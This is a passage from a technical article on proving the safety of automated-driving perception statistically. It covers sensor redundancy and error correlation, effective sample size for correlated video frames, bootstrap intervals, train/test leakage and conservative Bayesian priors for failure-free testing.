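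The zero-failure formula for confidence bounds requires 3.0 × 10⁷ hours for the same target. The difference comes entirely from the prior, and with *a* = 1 the two methods agree. Berk and colleagues call their prior conservative because, before any testing, it assigns a probability of only 1.13 × 10⁻¹¹ to the target being met. However, that figure depends on which tiny number replaces *b* = 0, and the prior reduces the required driving by more than a third.

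Error rates also change with the weather over minutes and hours, so the plan divides the test time in proportion to the weather in the region of use. A region with 65% sun, 15% rain, 15% cloud and 5% snow requires 12.48 million hours in sun, 2.88 million each in rain and under cloud, and 0.96 million in snow. The total then reflects that region's average error rate, but a region with different weather would need different shares. The team considers a test this long infeasible in most practical settings.

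### Three sensors instead of one

Redundancy could make the test much shorter. Berk and colleagues model three identical sensors that take a majority vote, so the system errs only when at least two err in the same measurement. If each sensor errs with a small probability *p* and their errors are independent, the system errs with a probability of about 3*p*². Three such sensors, each making 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, would produce 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ system errors per hour.

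But a gust of rain can affect all three sensors at once. The correlation ρ between two sensors' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For rare errors, it is close to the probability that one sensor errs when another does. Each pair then errs together with probability ρ*p* instead of *p*². There are three pairs, so the system errs with a probability of about 3ρ*p*, as long as ρ is small but much larger than *p*.

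The table combines results that the team reports with others calculated from its model.

| Correlation ρ | System errors per hour, if each sensor makes 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours per sensor to show 10⁻⁷ for the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 40 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | about 580 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 570,000 |
| 0.6 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | about 17 million |
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 19.2 million |

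A correlation of only 10⁻⁵ makes the system's error rate about seven million times as high as it would be if the sensors' errors were independent, and at a correlation of 0.6, three sensors are hardly better than one. The 40 hours in the first row also depend on each error lasting a single measurement. If errors lasted a second, independent sensors would have overlapping errors about 40 times as often. The voting rule is a simplification, and Berk and colleagues expect real methods of combining sensor data to do better.

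Measured correlations between the errors of neural networks are high. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for CIFAR-10. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for CIFAR-10. Using different architectures or starting values had almost no effect. With separate training images, each letter network was wrong on about 10% of letters. If their errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on 1.1% of letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies 6.5%.

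These networks were given the same images and made many errors, so the figures may not apply to a camera paired with a radar. Networks given views of a three-dimensional digit from different directions had less correlated errors, but the errors were still not independent enough to reduce the test data needed by as much as hoped. An extra training objective reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate.

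Engineers who want to rely on a low correlation also have to demonstrate it. With ρ = 10⁻⁴, each sensor in the table may make about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ errors per hour. To show at 95% confidence that ρ is no higher, the engineers would need about 30,000 errors by one sensor without a simultaneous error by another. Collecting them would take 90 million hours for one pair. Pooling all three pairs would reduce this to 30 million hours, as long as the classical test of a single sensor. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise find that proving a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

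### Estimating reliability without knowing the truth

To count a sensor's errors on the road, someone also has to know what was really there. Redundant sensors offer a partial substitute. If three sensors report whether an object is present, and their errors are independent, the rates at which they disagree determine how often each is wrong. With *d*₁₂ as the disagreement rate between sensors 1 and 2, the error rate *e*₁ of sensor 1 satisfies

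(1 − 2*e*₁)² = (1 − 2*d*₁₂)(1 − 2*d*₁₃) / (1 − 2*d*₂₃).

If every pair disagrees 3.9% of the time, the estimated error rate of each sensor is about 2%. Suppose that all three fail together in another 1% of cases. The disagreement rates hardly change and the estimate stays at 2%, but the true error rate is 3%. Retrained networks that share a mistake cause the same problem.

In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate sensor reliability by using redundant sensors in driving data published by Waymo. They converted each sensor's list of objects into a map of occupied and empty areas, then fitted a model to the maps. Some estimates came close to the sensors' actual reliability, but the method was not robust to changes in its parameters. In a field test without reference data, engineers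 could not check which parameter settings gave accurate estimates.

### Why detection scores are not hazard rates

Researchers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A reported box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Accepting less certain detections raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over object types such as cars and pedestrians.

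No formula converts this number into hazards per hour, because it contains no driving time and combines many confidence thresholds, although a car may use only one. Missing a distant parked car lowers it as much as missing a pedestrian directly ahead. It also doesn't distinguish 20 isolated misses from a full second of continuous misses. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) adds that the danger depends on the driving software, since one planner may cope well with false alarms while another may brake hard for each one.

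Safety-weighted metrics address some of these problems. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025, first presented in 2020) considers an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the urgency of each missed object by the likely severity of a collision. For vehicles, urgency is close to 1 when a collision is one second away and close to 0 at four seconds. The worst miss in a frame gets a weight of 16, the next worst 4 and all others 1, so that many good detections cannot hide one dangerous miss. The full metric also scores lane detection.

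They applied it to 4,995 frames from 159 scenarios that each end in a collision. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974, but the object safety score averaged 0.697 and fell as low as 0.019. In one scenario, the system missed a car approaching from the left. As the car came closer over 28 frames, the safety score dropped from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

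The errors came from statistical models of sensors, so these results demonstrate the metric but do not rate any real detector. A safety score of 0.697 is not a probability. Every scenario ends in a collision, so the average score does not describe ordinary driving. Gamerdinger and colleagues say that their metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. It can help engineers find dangerous errors and compare detectors, but calculating a hazard rate requires another method.

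### From missed frames to crashes

One way to obtain a hazard rate is to multiply the number of dangerous situations per hour by the probability that perception errors cause a crash in one of them. Salay and colleagues do this for a car approaching a stopped vehicle, using PointPillars, a network that detects objects in data from lidar (a laser-based distance sensor).

1. In the worst case, losing sight of the stopped car for 0.48 seconds delays braking enough to cause a crash. That is five frames at ten frames per second. Because the tracker covers the first nine misses, the detector must miss the car at least 14 times during an approach of up to 55 frames.
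2. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence gives upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%.
3. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 in 55 frames is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach.
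4. The team assumes one such approach every 500 meters. The resulting bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

At 40 km/h, the car makes 80 approaches per hour, so the bound is 0.008 crashes per hour, or about one every 125 hours. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after any 14 misses.

Other steps are too optimistic. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the bound, although the detector missed only three cars in them. The team used a normal approximation, which is unreliable for so few misses. The exact binomial formula gives a 99% limit of 14.2% instead of 11.0%, which raises the final bound more than eightfold. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses are not independent for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were like this, the probability of a crash per approach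 would rise by 10⁻³, ten times the entire bound.

A simulation can include this dependence and the response of the driving software. Piazzoni and colleagues use a perception error model, which takes the true positions of all objects and returns the likely output of the sensors and detector. For each object, a two-state Markov chain switches between "detected" and "missed", and the probability of staying in the missed state is the persistence *r*. The chain's transition probabilities depend on the object's direction, its distance and how much of it is visible. The model also adds random errors to the positions of detected objects.

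The team estimated the model by running the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They then connected the model to Apollo's driving software in a simulator. In 500 runs with a pedestrian stepping into the road, the car with only a front camera came within one meter of the pedestrian 99.2% of the time. This never happened with lidar alone or with camera, lidar and radar together. The camera system misjudged the pedestrian's position so badly that the car did not anticipate the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem, because the camera system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did.

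Even with no close approaches in 500 simulated runs, the 95% confidence limit allows for one in up to 0.6% of such encounters, assuming the error model is correct. That assumption is hard to check, and Piazzoni and colleagues say proper validation would require physical tests. Their model generates no false alarms, so it cannot show how often the car would brake for an object that isn't there. The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, as long as the ten-frame hazard in the example above, so the recordings contain little information about how shorter errors begin and end.

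## How correlated sensor frames reduce the effective sample size

Most test data for driving come from continuous recordings. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames in an hour, and at 50 km/h the car moves only 46 centimeters between frames. If low sun hides a stop sign in one frame, it will almost certainly hide the sign in the next. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, likewise say that neighboring labeled frames in nuScenes, which are half a second apart, show the same objects from nearly the same position. A higher frame rate therefore adds many frames but little evidence about other signs, streets or weather.

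Schmidt and Günnemann (2023), in *Stream-based Active Learning by Exploiting Temporal Properties in Perception*, measured how redundant such recordings are for training. Their networks classified camera images by whether the car was in a city, on a highway, on a country road or at a construction site. Training on about 21% of the labels, with frames chosen from the recorded drives by the team's own method, matched the accuracy of training on all of them. For one of the two networks, choosing frames at random worked second best, and they think the redundancy of the data may explain this.

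Correlated frames in a test set make the measured failure rate much less certain than the same number of independent frames would, but they do not bias it.

### The variance of a measured failure rate

The usual way to discount correlated frames is to compare variances. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if the detector fails on frame *i* and 0 otherwise, with failure probability *x* and variance σ² = *x*(1 − *x*). The autocorrelation ρ_k is the correlation between the outcomes on two frames *k* steps apart. The measured failure rate is the average of *N* outcomes, and its variance can be derived in four steps.

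1. The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs of frames, divided by *N*².
2. Each frame paired with itself contributes σ². There are 2(*N* − *k*) ordered pairs at a distance of *k* steps, and each of them contributes σ²ρ_k.
3. The variance is therefore (σ²/*N*) · (1 + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/*N*) ρ_k), summed over *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. If the correlation dies out long before the recording ends, the factor 1 − *k*/*N* is close to 1 wherever it matters.
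4. With *N* independent frames, the variance would be σ²/*N*. The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

*N_eff* = *N* / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_k).

If the correlation shrinks by the same factor ρ with every step, then ρ_k = ρ^*k*, the sum is ρ/(1 − ρ), and the formula becomes

*N_eff* = *N* · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, give an example in which 4,096 measurements are worth about 2,731 independent ones if the correlation ρ is 0.2, and only 455 if ρ is 0.8.

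*Statistical Test Planning for the F-47 ANS*, a US Air Force Academy course unit, expresses the same formula in terms of time for the position errors of an aircraft navigation system. The correlation time is how long the autocorrelation takes to fall to 37%. As long as the interval between measurements is much shorter than that, *N_eff* is the length of the recording divided by twice the correlation time and does not depend on the sampling rate. With a correlation time of 15 seconds, a 15-minute flight recorded ten times per second yields 9,000 measurements, equivalent to 30 independent ones. To get the equivalent of 300, the engineers must record for 150 minutes.

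### Frames grouped into scenes

The nuScenes data consist of short, separate scenes. For grouped data like these, statisticians use a simpler model in which any two frames of one scene have the same correlation ρ and frames from different scenes are independent. *N_eff* then follows from a short proof, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives for repeated attempts by a model at the same task. In a scene with *m* frames, the number of failures has a variance made up of *m* variances σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances ρσ², or *m*σ² · (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) in total. The factor in parentheses is the design effect, and

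*N_eff* = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labeled frames from 150 scenes, about 40 per scene.

| Correlation between frames of one scene | Equivalent number of independent frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,019 |
| 0.01 | about 4,330 |
| 0.1 | about 1,230 |
| 0.5 | about 290 |
| 1 | 150 |

Suppose the detector fails on 5% of these frames. If they were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.55 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be 2.5 points.

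Labeling ten times as many frames in the same scenes would raise the effective sample size only from 293 to 299. Spreading the labels over more scenes helps far more. Labeling two frames in each of 3,000 scenes would give 6,000 frames, equivalent to 4,000 independent ones if the correlation between frames of a scene stayed the same.

The value of 0.5 is only an assumption. The effective sample size depends on the correlation between failures, which can be lower than the similarity of the images suggests. A detector whose score is close to the decision threshold may miss a sign in one frame and detect it in an almost identical one.

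Patel and Jung studied lidar detectors that discard uncertain detections. They asked whether a threshold chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, still keeps the share of wrong detections below a limit in another, such as rain. Each of their 240 tests could show that the detector met the limit, show that it exceeded the limit, or be inconclusive. They got a definite answer from 168 tests when they counted every frame as an independent case, but from only 5, all at the loosest limit of 10%, when they counted each recorded sequence as one case.

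Most of this follows from the zero-failure formula. At the error probability chosen for each test, showing that a limit of 1% is met takes at least 368 independent sequences, even if none contains a wrong detection. The nuScenes test part had 67. For a limit of 10%, the minimum is 36, and the test part had only 9 to 12 scenes with rain.

### Failure-free recordings

Putting an effective sample size into the rule of three gives only an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic, because the design effect describes a variance and the binomial formula needs the probability of a particular count. For a recording without failures, the engineer needs the probability that a bad detector would get through the whole recording without failing. That probability depends on how often failures begin, because a detector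 whose failures are rare but long may have none during the recording.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model by Klotz that describes this with the failure probability *x*, here per frame, and the persistence *r*. These two numbers determine how often a failure begins. Let *b* be the probability that a frame fails when the previous one succeeded. For the failure probability to stay at *x* from frame to frame,

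*x* = *x* · *r* + (1 − *x*) · *b*, so *b* = (1 − *r*)*x* / (1 − *x*).

A run of *n* frames without failure requires a success on the first frame and then no new failure on the other *n* − 1. Its probability is

(1 − *x*) · (1 − (1 − *r*)*x*/(1 − *x*))^(*n* − 1).

If *r* = *x*, a failure in one frame does not make a failure in the next more likely, and the expression becomes (1 − *x*)^*n*, the formula for independent cases. If *r* = 1, a failure never ends, and the probability of a failure-free run is 1 − *x* whatever its length, so a million frames provide no more evidence than one. Between these extremes, for small *x*, the probability is close to e^(−*n*(1 − *r*)*x*). A failure-free run of *n* frames therefore provides about as much evidence as *n*(1 − *r*) independent failure-free frames.

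A failure-free recording of one million frames at 30 frames per second covers a little over nine hours of driving. Suppose the detector's failures, when they occur, last two seconds on average, or 60 frames. Since the average failure lasts 1/(1 − *r*) frames, 1 − *r* = 1/60, and the million frames are equivalent to about 16,700 independent ones. The 95% bound on the failure probability per frame therefore rises from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. A camera running at 10 frames per second would have recorded only 333,000 frames in the same time, but the average failure would have lasted 20 frames, so the recording would still be equivalent to about 16,700 independent frames.

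For the same recording, the variance formula gives half as many as the other method. In the Klotz model the autocorrelation shrinks by a factor of almost exactly *r* per frame when *x* is small, so *N*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) gives about 8,400. The variance in the number of failed frames includes variation in both the number of failures and their length. A recording without failures has no lengths to vary, so only the number of failures matters. If every failure lasted exactly two seconds, both methods would give 16,700.

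Putting 8,400 into the rule of three gives a bound of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. This bound is conservative, but it is not guaranteed to be conservative in other models.

### Getting an honest interval from a recording

If the test did produce failures, engineers can estimate from the data how much the result varies from scene to scene. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for a network that warns when a driving system's planned path would bring the car too close to another road user. They used a scene-level bootstrap on the 150 nuScenes validation scenes.

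1. Draw 150 scenes at random from the 150, putting each one back after drawing it. Some scenes come up several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all frames of every drawn scene together, so that the correlation within scenes is the same as in the original data.
3. Compute the score on this new set.
4. Repeat the procedure 2,000 times. The range that remains after cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the scores is the 95% interval.

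For one driving system, the warning network had an average precision of 61.8% (interval 48.8% to 72.9%). To compare two methods, the team computed both scores on each resampled set and took the difference. On another driving system, the network scored 7.1 percentage points higher than a simple rule, but the interval was −0.9 to 14.9, so the team did not consider the difference significant.

Scenes from the same drive may still resemble each other. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) therefore computes a second interval by resampling whole driving logs with all their scenes. For four of the changes it examines, this second interval includes zero.

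A continuous nine-hour recording has no separate scenes to resample, so engineers using the block bootstrap cut it into blocks of, say, one minute and resample those. The blocks must be much longer than the failures. If failures last two seconds and blocks last one, the bootstrap treats the two halves of a failure as separate events, and the confidence interval is too narrow. Hour-long blocks would avoid this but leave only nine to resample.

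A bootstrap gives no useful interval when the test produced no failures, because every resampled set also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero. Engineers can instead apply the zero-failure formula to the number of scenes. If a detector had no failures in 150 validation scenes, the formula would give a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the share of scenes with a failure. Those scenes add up to only about 50 minutes of driving, so the corresponding bound on the rate of new failures would be about 3.6 per hour.

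Thinning means keeping only frames that are far enough apart. The USAFA unit describes a common rule, which is to space them so that the autocorrelation has fallen to 10%. For failures that last two seconds on average, this means keeping one frame every 4.6 seconds, or about 7,300 of the million frames. If they all pass, the bound is 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the bound from the full recording. Thinning can also miss a failure that begins and ends between two kept frames. It is a poor choice when the whole recording is already labeled, but it makes sense before labeling, because 7,300 labels cost far less than a million.

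The last method is to count episodes. Engineers treat each unbroken run of failed frames as one episode and divide the number of episodes by the hours driven, much as Berk and colleagues did in their test plan. Two runs separated by one correct frame probably have the same cause, so engineers should decide in advance how long a gap must be to separate two episodes. If there are no episodes in 9.25 hours, the 95% bound is 0.32 new failures per hour. This bound requires no assumption about how long a failure lasts, though the episodes must be independent. The average duration is needed only to convert the bound into a failure probability per frame. At two seconds per failure, 0.32 failures per hour is about 0.65 seconds of failure per hour, which again gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

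Failures and cases have to be counted in the same unit, whatever that unit is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a published evaluation of the language model Claude 2 that used different units for the two. The developers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 responses in all, but reported only that four *prompts* had led to a harmful result. These figures are not enough to calculate how often a single response is harmful.

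### Near-copies in both training and test data

Correlation between frames makes the estimated failure rate less certain, and it also makes the estimate too low when near-copies of test frames end up in the training data. This happens easily if engineers pool all frames from their recordings and assign each one at random to training or testing. With an 80/20 split, a test frame from the middle of a drive has at least one immediate neighbor in the training set 96% of the time. The network can do well on that frame by memorizing the neighbor, which it could not do on streets that are not in the training data.

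Engineers can keep nearly identical frames from ending up on both sides of a split by splitting the data by drive. *FLINT* (2026), which trains small networks to judge where a vehicle can drive off-road, assigns each of its 49 recorded runs as a whole to training or validation instead of dividing up their 104,083 frames. Patel and Jung report that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, lists nearly identical frames on both sides of a split as a lack of independence.

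In *The frame-level leakage trap*, Woo (2026) measured the effect on frames from an animated film, using networks that had to separate the color of each surface from the light falling on it. Woo trained three types of network with three random seeds each and compared splitting the data by frame with splitting it by scene. Splitting by frame raised the test score by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels for all three types, which makes the mean squared error look 31% to 37% smaller than it is on unseen scenes. With longer training, the gap exceeded 10 decibels, more than a tenfold difference in mean squared error, as one would expect if the networks memorize more of each scene over time.

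The evidence from driving data is less exact. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) moved copies into the training data of an automotive image set and measured the effect on the score. If a split already leaked, adding more copies never raised the score by more than 5%. The paper's leakage check, which is based on these findings, indicated that a split of KITTI, another public driving dataset, was leaking even though it contained no exact duplicates.

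Splitting by drive is not always enough, because two drives may follow the same street. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the standard splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 include some of the same places in both training and test data. When researchers split the data by location instead, networks that draw road maps from sensor data did significantly worse, which cast doubt on some earlier conclusions about which designs work best. Schmidt and Günnemann avoided this problem in recordings from a video game by planning routes that do not overlap.

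The effect can also be small. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compared the two splits on 2,048 image patches with 30 random seeds. The score, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, averaged 0.913 when patches were assigned at random and 0.903 when all patches from a scene were kept on the same side of the split. The random split scored higher for only 20 of the 30 seeds. The result may differ from Woo's because neighboring satellite patches show different ground, whereas consecutive video frames show the same objects.

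### Generalization bounds for dependent data

Correlation also affects the generalization bounds, since most of them assume independent training examples. Researchers have extended them to sequences by a method called blocking, which Bin Yu used in 1994 and Mohri and Rostamizadeh applied to learning bounds in 2008. Blocking requires distant parts of a sequence to be nearly independent, a property called mixing. The analyst divides the sequence into blocks and keeps one example from each, so the kept examples are far apart. An ordinary bound then applies to these examples, with a small extra probability of error for the remaining dependence.

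Gahtan and Bronstein derive such a bound for networks that predict the next value of a time series. With about 18,000 examples and a correlation of 0.8 between neighboring values, blocking leaves only about 230 widely spaced examples. For an error measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the sampling term alone is 27 percentage points at δ = 5%, before anything is added for the network's flexibility. The measured gaps were orders of magnitude smaller than the bounds. The theorem also assumes that the distribution stays the same throughout the sequence, which is not true of a drive that starts in a city and ends on a highway.

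Gahtan and Bronstein tested whether dependence itself helps or harms learning. They generated series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus random noise, and trained networks on series with the same *effective* length. To reach an effective length of 2,000, a weakly dependent series (ρ = 0.2) needed 3,000 values and a strongly dependent one (ρ = 0.8) needed 18,000. The average generalization gap was 0.074 for the weakly dependent series and 0.018 for the strongly dependent one. They conclude that stronger dependence can improve generalization when the amount of information is equal, although it can appear to do the opposite when series of equal raw length are compared.

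There are two reasons for caution about that conclusion. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but the means and standard deviations it gives for twelve runs per condition imply a value between 0.04 and 0.05. The result also has a simpler explanation. *N_eff* measures how precisely a series can be used to estimate its *average*, whereas the network has to learn how each value depends on the ones before it. Each step adds new noise, and therefore new information about that relation, and the strongly dependent series had six times as many steps. The effective sample size of a recording therefore depends on what is being estimated from it.

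### Dependence that the test cannot show

The calculation for the failure-free recording assumed that failures last two seconds on average. The recording provides no evidence for that figure, because it contains no failures whose duration or correlation could be measured. If failures last ten seconds on average, the bound on the failure probability per frame is 9 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Engineers can take the duration from failures of an earlier version of the detector, but then they assume that the failures they have not yet found last about as long as those they have already fixed. Salako and Zhao note that every such model, including the one with independent cases, is an assumption, and their method includes the uncertainty about *r* in the assessment.

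Dependence also extends beyond a single scene. Patel and Jung point out that nuScenes scenes cut from one continuous log share the vehicle, the day and the weather, so even their count of sequences may overstate the effective sample size. Drives in one city share sign designs, street lighting and local driving habits. Cars of one model have the same type of camera, mounted the same way.

Suppose, for example, that the detector fails on 0.11% of frames in one in eleven cities, where the signs look different, and never fails anywhere else. Its average failure rate over all cities is 10⁻⁴ per frame. Engineers test it on a million frames, 250,000 in each of four randomly chosen cities. If the frames were independent, the engineers would expect about 100 failures, and a test with no failures would be practically impossible. But the test has no failures whenever none of the four cities has the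 unusual signs, and the probability of that is (10/11)⁴, or 68%.

In this example, the correlation between failures on two frames from the same city is 0.001, which is strong for failures this rare. If the component fails on one frame, the probability that it fails on any other frame from that city rises from 0.01% to 0.11%.

Knowing the exact correlation would still not be enough to interpret the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a beta-binomial model for grouped cases, in which each group has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. With the same average failure rate and the same correlation of 0.001, this model gives an 11% chance of a failure-free test instead of 68%. The chances differ because the failure rates are spread differently over the cities, and a failure-free test in four cities gives almost no information about that spread.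 More frames from the same four cities would not help, but a shorter test in forty cities would, because there is only a 2% chance that all forty would be harmless.

A similar problem arises when a developer relies on many different tests instead of many frames. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) considers candidate models that must pass every test in a suite before release. He assumes that there are 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one, and that an unacceptable candidate passes each test 30% of the time and an acceptable one 95% of the time. Pollanen calculates how many tests the suite needs for 99% of the released models to be acceptable.

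| Latent correlation between tests | Tests needed | Acceptable models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | just under 10% |

Similar tests tend to miss the same flaws, so each additional test removes fewer of the remaining bad candidate models. The figures come from a mathematical model, not from measurements of real test suites. It assumes that all tests have the same error rates and that a single normally distributed factor correlates their errors, equally strongly for good and bad candidates. The correlation in the table is between hidden scores behind the pass and fail results, so nobody can read it directly from those results or compare it directly with the correlation between frames. Pollanen also finds that a single effective number of independent tests generally cannot reproduce both how many bad candidates pass and how many good ones do.

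In another of the paper's examples, a team has 500 candidates, 10 of them acceptable, and releases only those that pass all 12 tests. The team assumes a correlation of 0.2 and expects 94% of the released models to be acceptable. If the correlation is really 0.4, 62% of them are acceptable.

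## Combining test results with earlier evidence

Few projects can reach a strict target by testing alone, but engineers usually know more about a detector than its test score. They may have audited the dataset, verified parts of the system or observed an earlier version on the road for two years. Bayes' theorem can combine such knowledge with test results. An assessor expresses the knowledge as a probability distribution over the pfd, called the prior, then updates it with the test results to get a new distribution, called the posterior.

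### One test, two priors

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each possible pfd *x* by the probability that a component with that pfd would have produced the test result. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For *n* failure-free cases, the probability of the result is (1 − *x*)^*n*. Assessors often choose a Beta distribution as the prior, with a density proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) · (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1), because the posterior is then also a Beta distribution. After *k* failures in *n* cases, *a* becomes *a* + *k* and *b* becomes *b* + *n* − *k*. With *a* = 1 and no failures, the posterior probability that the pfd is at most *p* is

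1 − (1 − *p*)^(*b* + *n*).

Suppose the stop-sign detector passes 1,000 signs without a failure, and the target is a pfd of 10⁻³. One assessor uses a uniform prior (*b* = 1). Another trusts the developers and chooses *b* = 2,302, which corresponds to 90% confidence, before any test, that the detector meets the target.

| Prior | Confidence in 10⁻³ before the test | After 1,000 failure-free signs | Failure-free signs needed for 99% |
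|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 | 0.1% | 63% | 4,602 |
| *b* = 2,302 | 90% | 96% | 2,301 |

Choosing *b* = 2,302 has the same effect as adding 2,301 failure-free signs that nobody tested.

The trusting assessor may have good reasons for the 90%. But the Beta distribution also implies a 21% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and a 99% probability that it is below 2 × 10⁻³, and the assessor may have no evidence for either. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that such extra assumptions are dangerous when a test produces few or no failures, because the result then depends heavily on the prior.

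### The worst prior that fits a stated belief

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids these extra assumptions in four steps.

1. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻³.
2. The assessor chooses a claim to test, for example that the pfd is at most 2 × 10⁻³.
3. Infinitely many priors agree with the stated belief. The method considers all of them and updates each with the test results.
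4. It reports the lowest confidence in the claim that any of these priors gives.

A theorem by Zhao and colleagues identifies the worst prior. Let θ be the prior confidence that the pfd is at most *g*, the developers' goal, and let *p* be the claimed limit, with *p* > *g*. After *n* failure-free cases, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − *g*)^*n* / [θ(1 − *g*)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

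The prior that gives this value has only two possible pfds, *g* with probability θ and a value just above *p* with probability 1 − θ. The proof first shows that three points can replace any prior without changing the posterior confidence: one at or below *g*, one between *g* and *p*, and one above *p*. Moving the middle point's probability to the point above *p* lowers the confidence. The confidence is then lowest when the lower point is at *g*, where a good detector is least likely to have a clean record, and the upper point is just above *p*, where a bad detector is most likely to have one.

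Solving for *n* gives the length of the test. For a required confidence *C* and small failure probabilities,

*n* ≈ ln[*C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*)θ)] / (*p* − *g*).

In the example from the four steps, about 750 failure-free signs are enough for 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 2 × 10⁻³, half of the 1,500 that the zero-failure formula requires. But if the claimed limit is 10⁻³, the same as in the belief, the confidence stays at 90% however long the test runs. This is because the belief allows a prior that puts 90% of the probability at 10⁻³ and 10% just above it, and no practical test can tell the two values apart. At 90% prior confidence and 95% required confidence, CBI needs fewer test cases than the zero-failure formula only if the claimed pfd is at least a third higher than the limit in the belief.

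Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) to examine an argument they had met in practice, including in the licensing of Sizewell B. The argument was roughly that, because experts are fairly confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻⁴, the plant's safety case can safely treat 10⁻³ as the true value. They calculated the worst-case probability that the next demand fails. Before any test, the worst prior assigns all the doubt to a component that always fails. If an expert has doubt *d* that the probability of failure is at most *y*, the worst-case probability is *y* + *d* − *yd*, so the expert needs 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴ to justify using 10⁻³.

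A short failure-free test greatly reduces the worst-case failure probability, because a component that always fails would have failed on the first demand. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.05% (5 × 10⁻⁴), the worst case falls from 1.05% to 0.057% after 50 failure-free demands. More testing cannot bring it below 0.05% unless the expert adds another belief.

Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from the belief that the software may have no faults. As a record without failures grows longer, it can then support stronger claims. An expert might believe this about a very simple program with a formal proof, but not about a camera detector already known to miss some signs.

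Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for predicting failure-free operation and use it to measure how much the shape of a prior can matter. They keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of pfd. Littlewood and Wright's requirement of a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands takes 4,602 failure-free demands to meet under the uniform prior. Under the worst prior with the same three probabilities, it takes 39,000 to 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. The roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within each range.

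The worst prior also depends on what the assessor wants to know. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the expected failure rate gives overly optimistic results when used to calculate confidence in a limit on that rate, and vice versa.

### Road testing with prior knowledge

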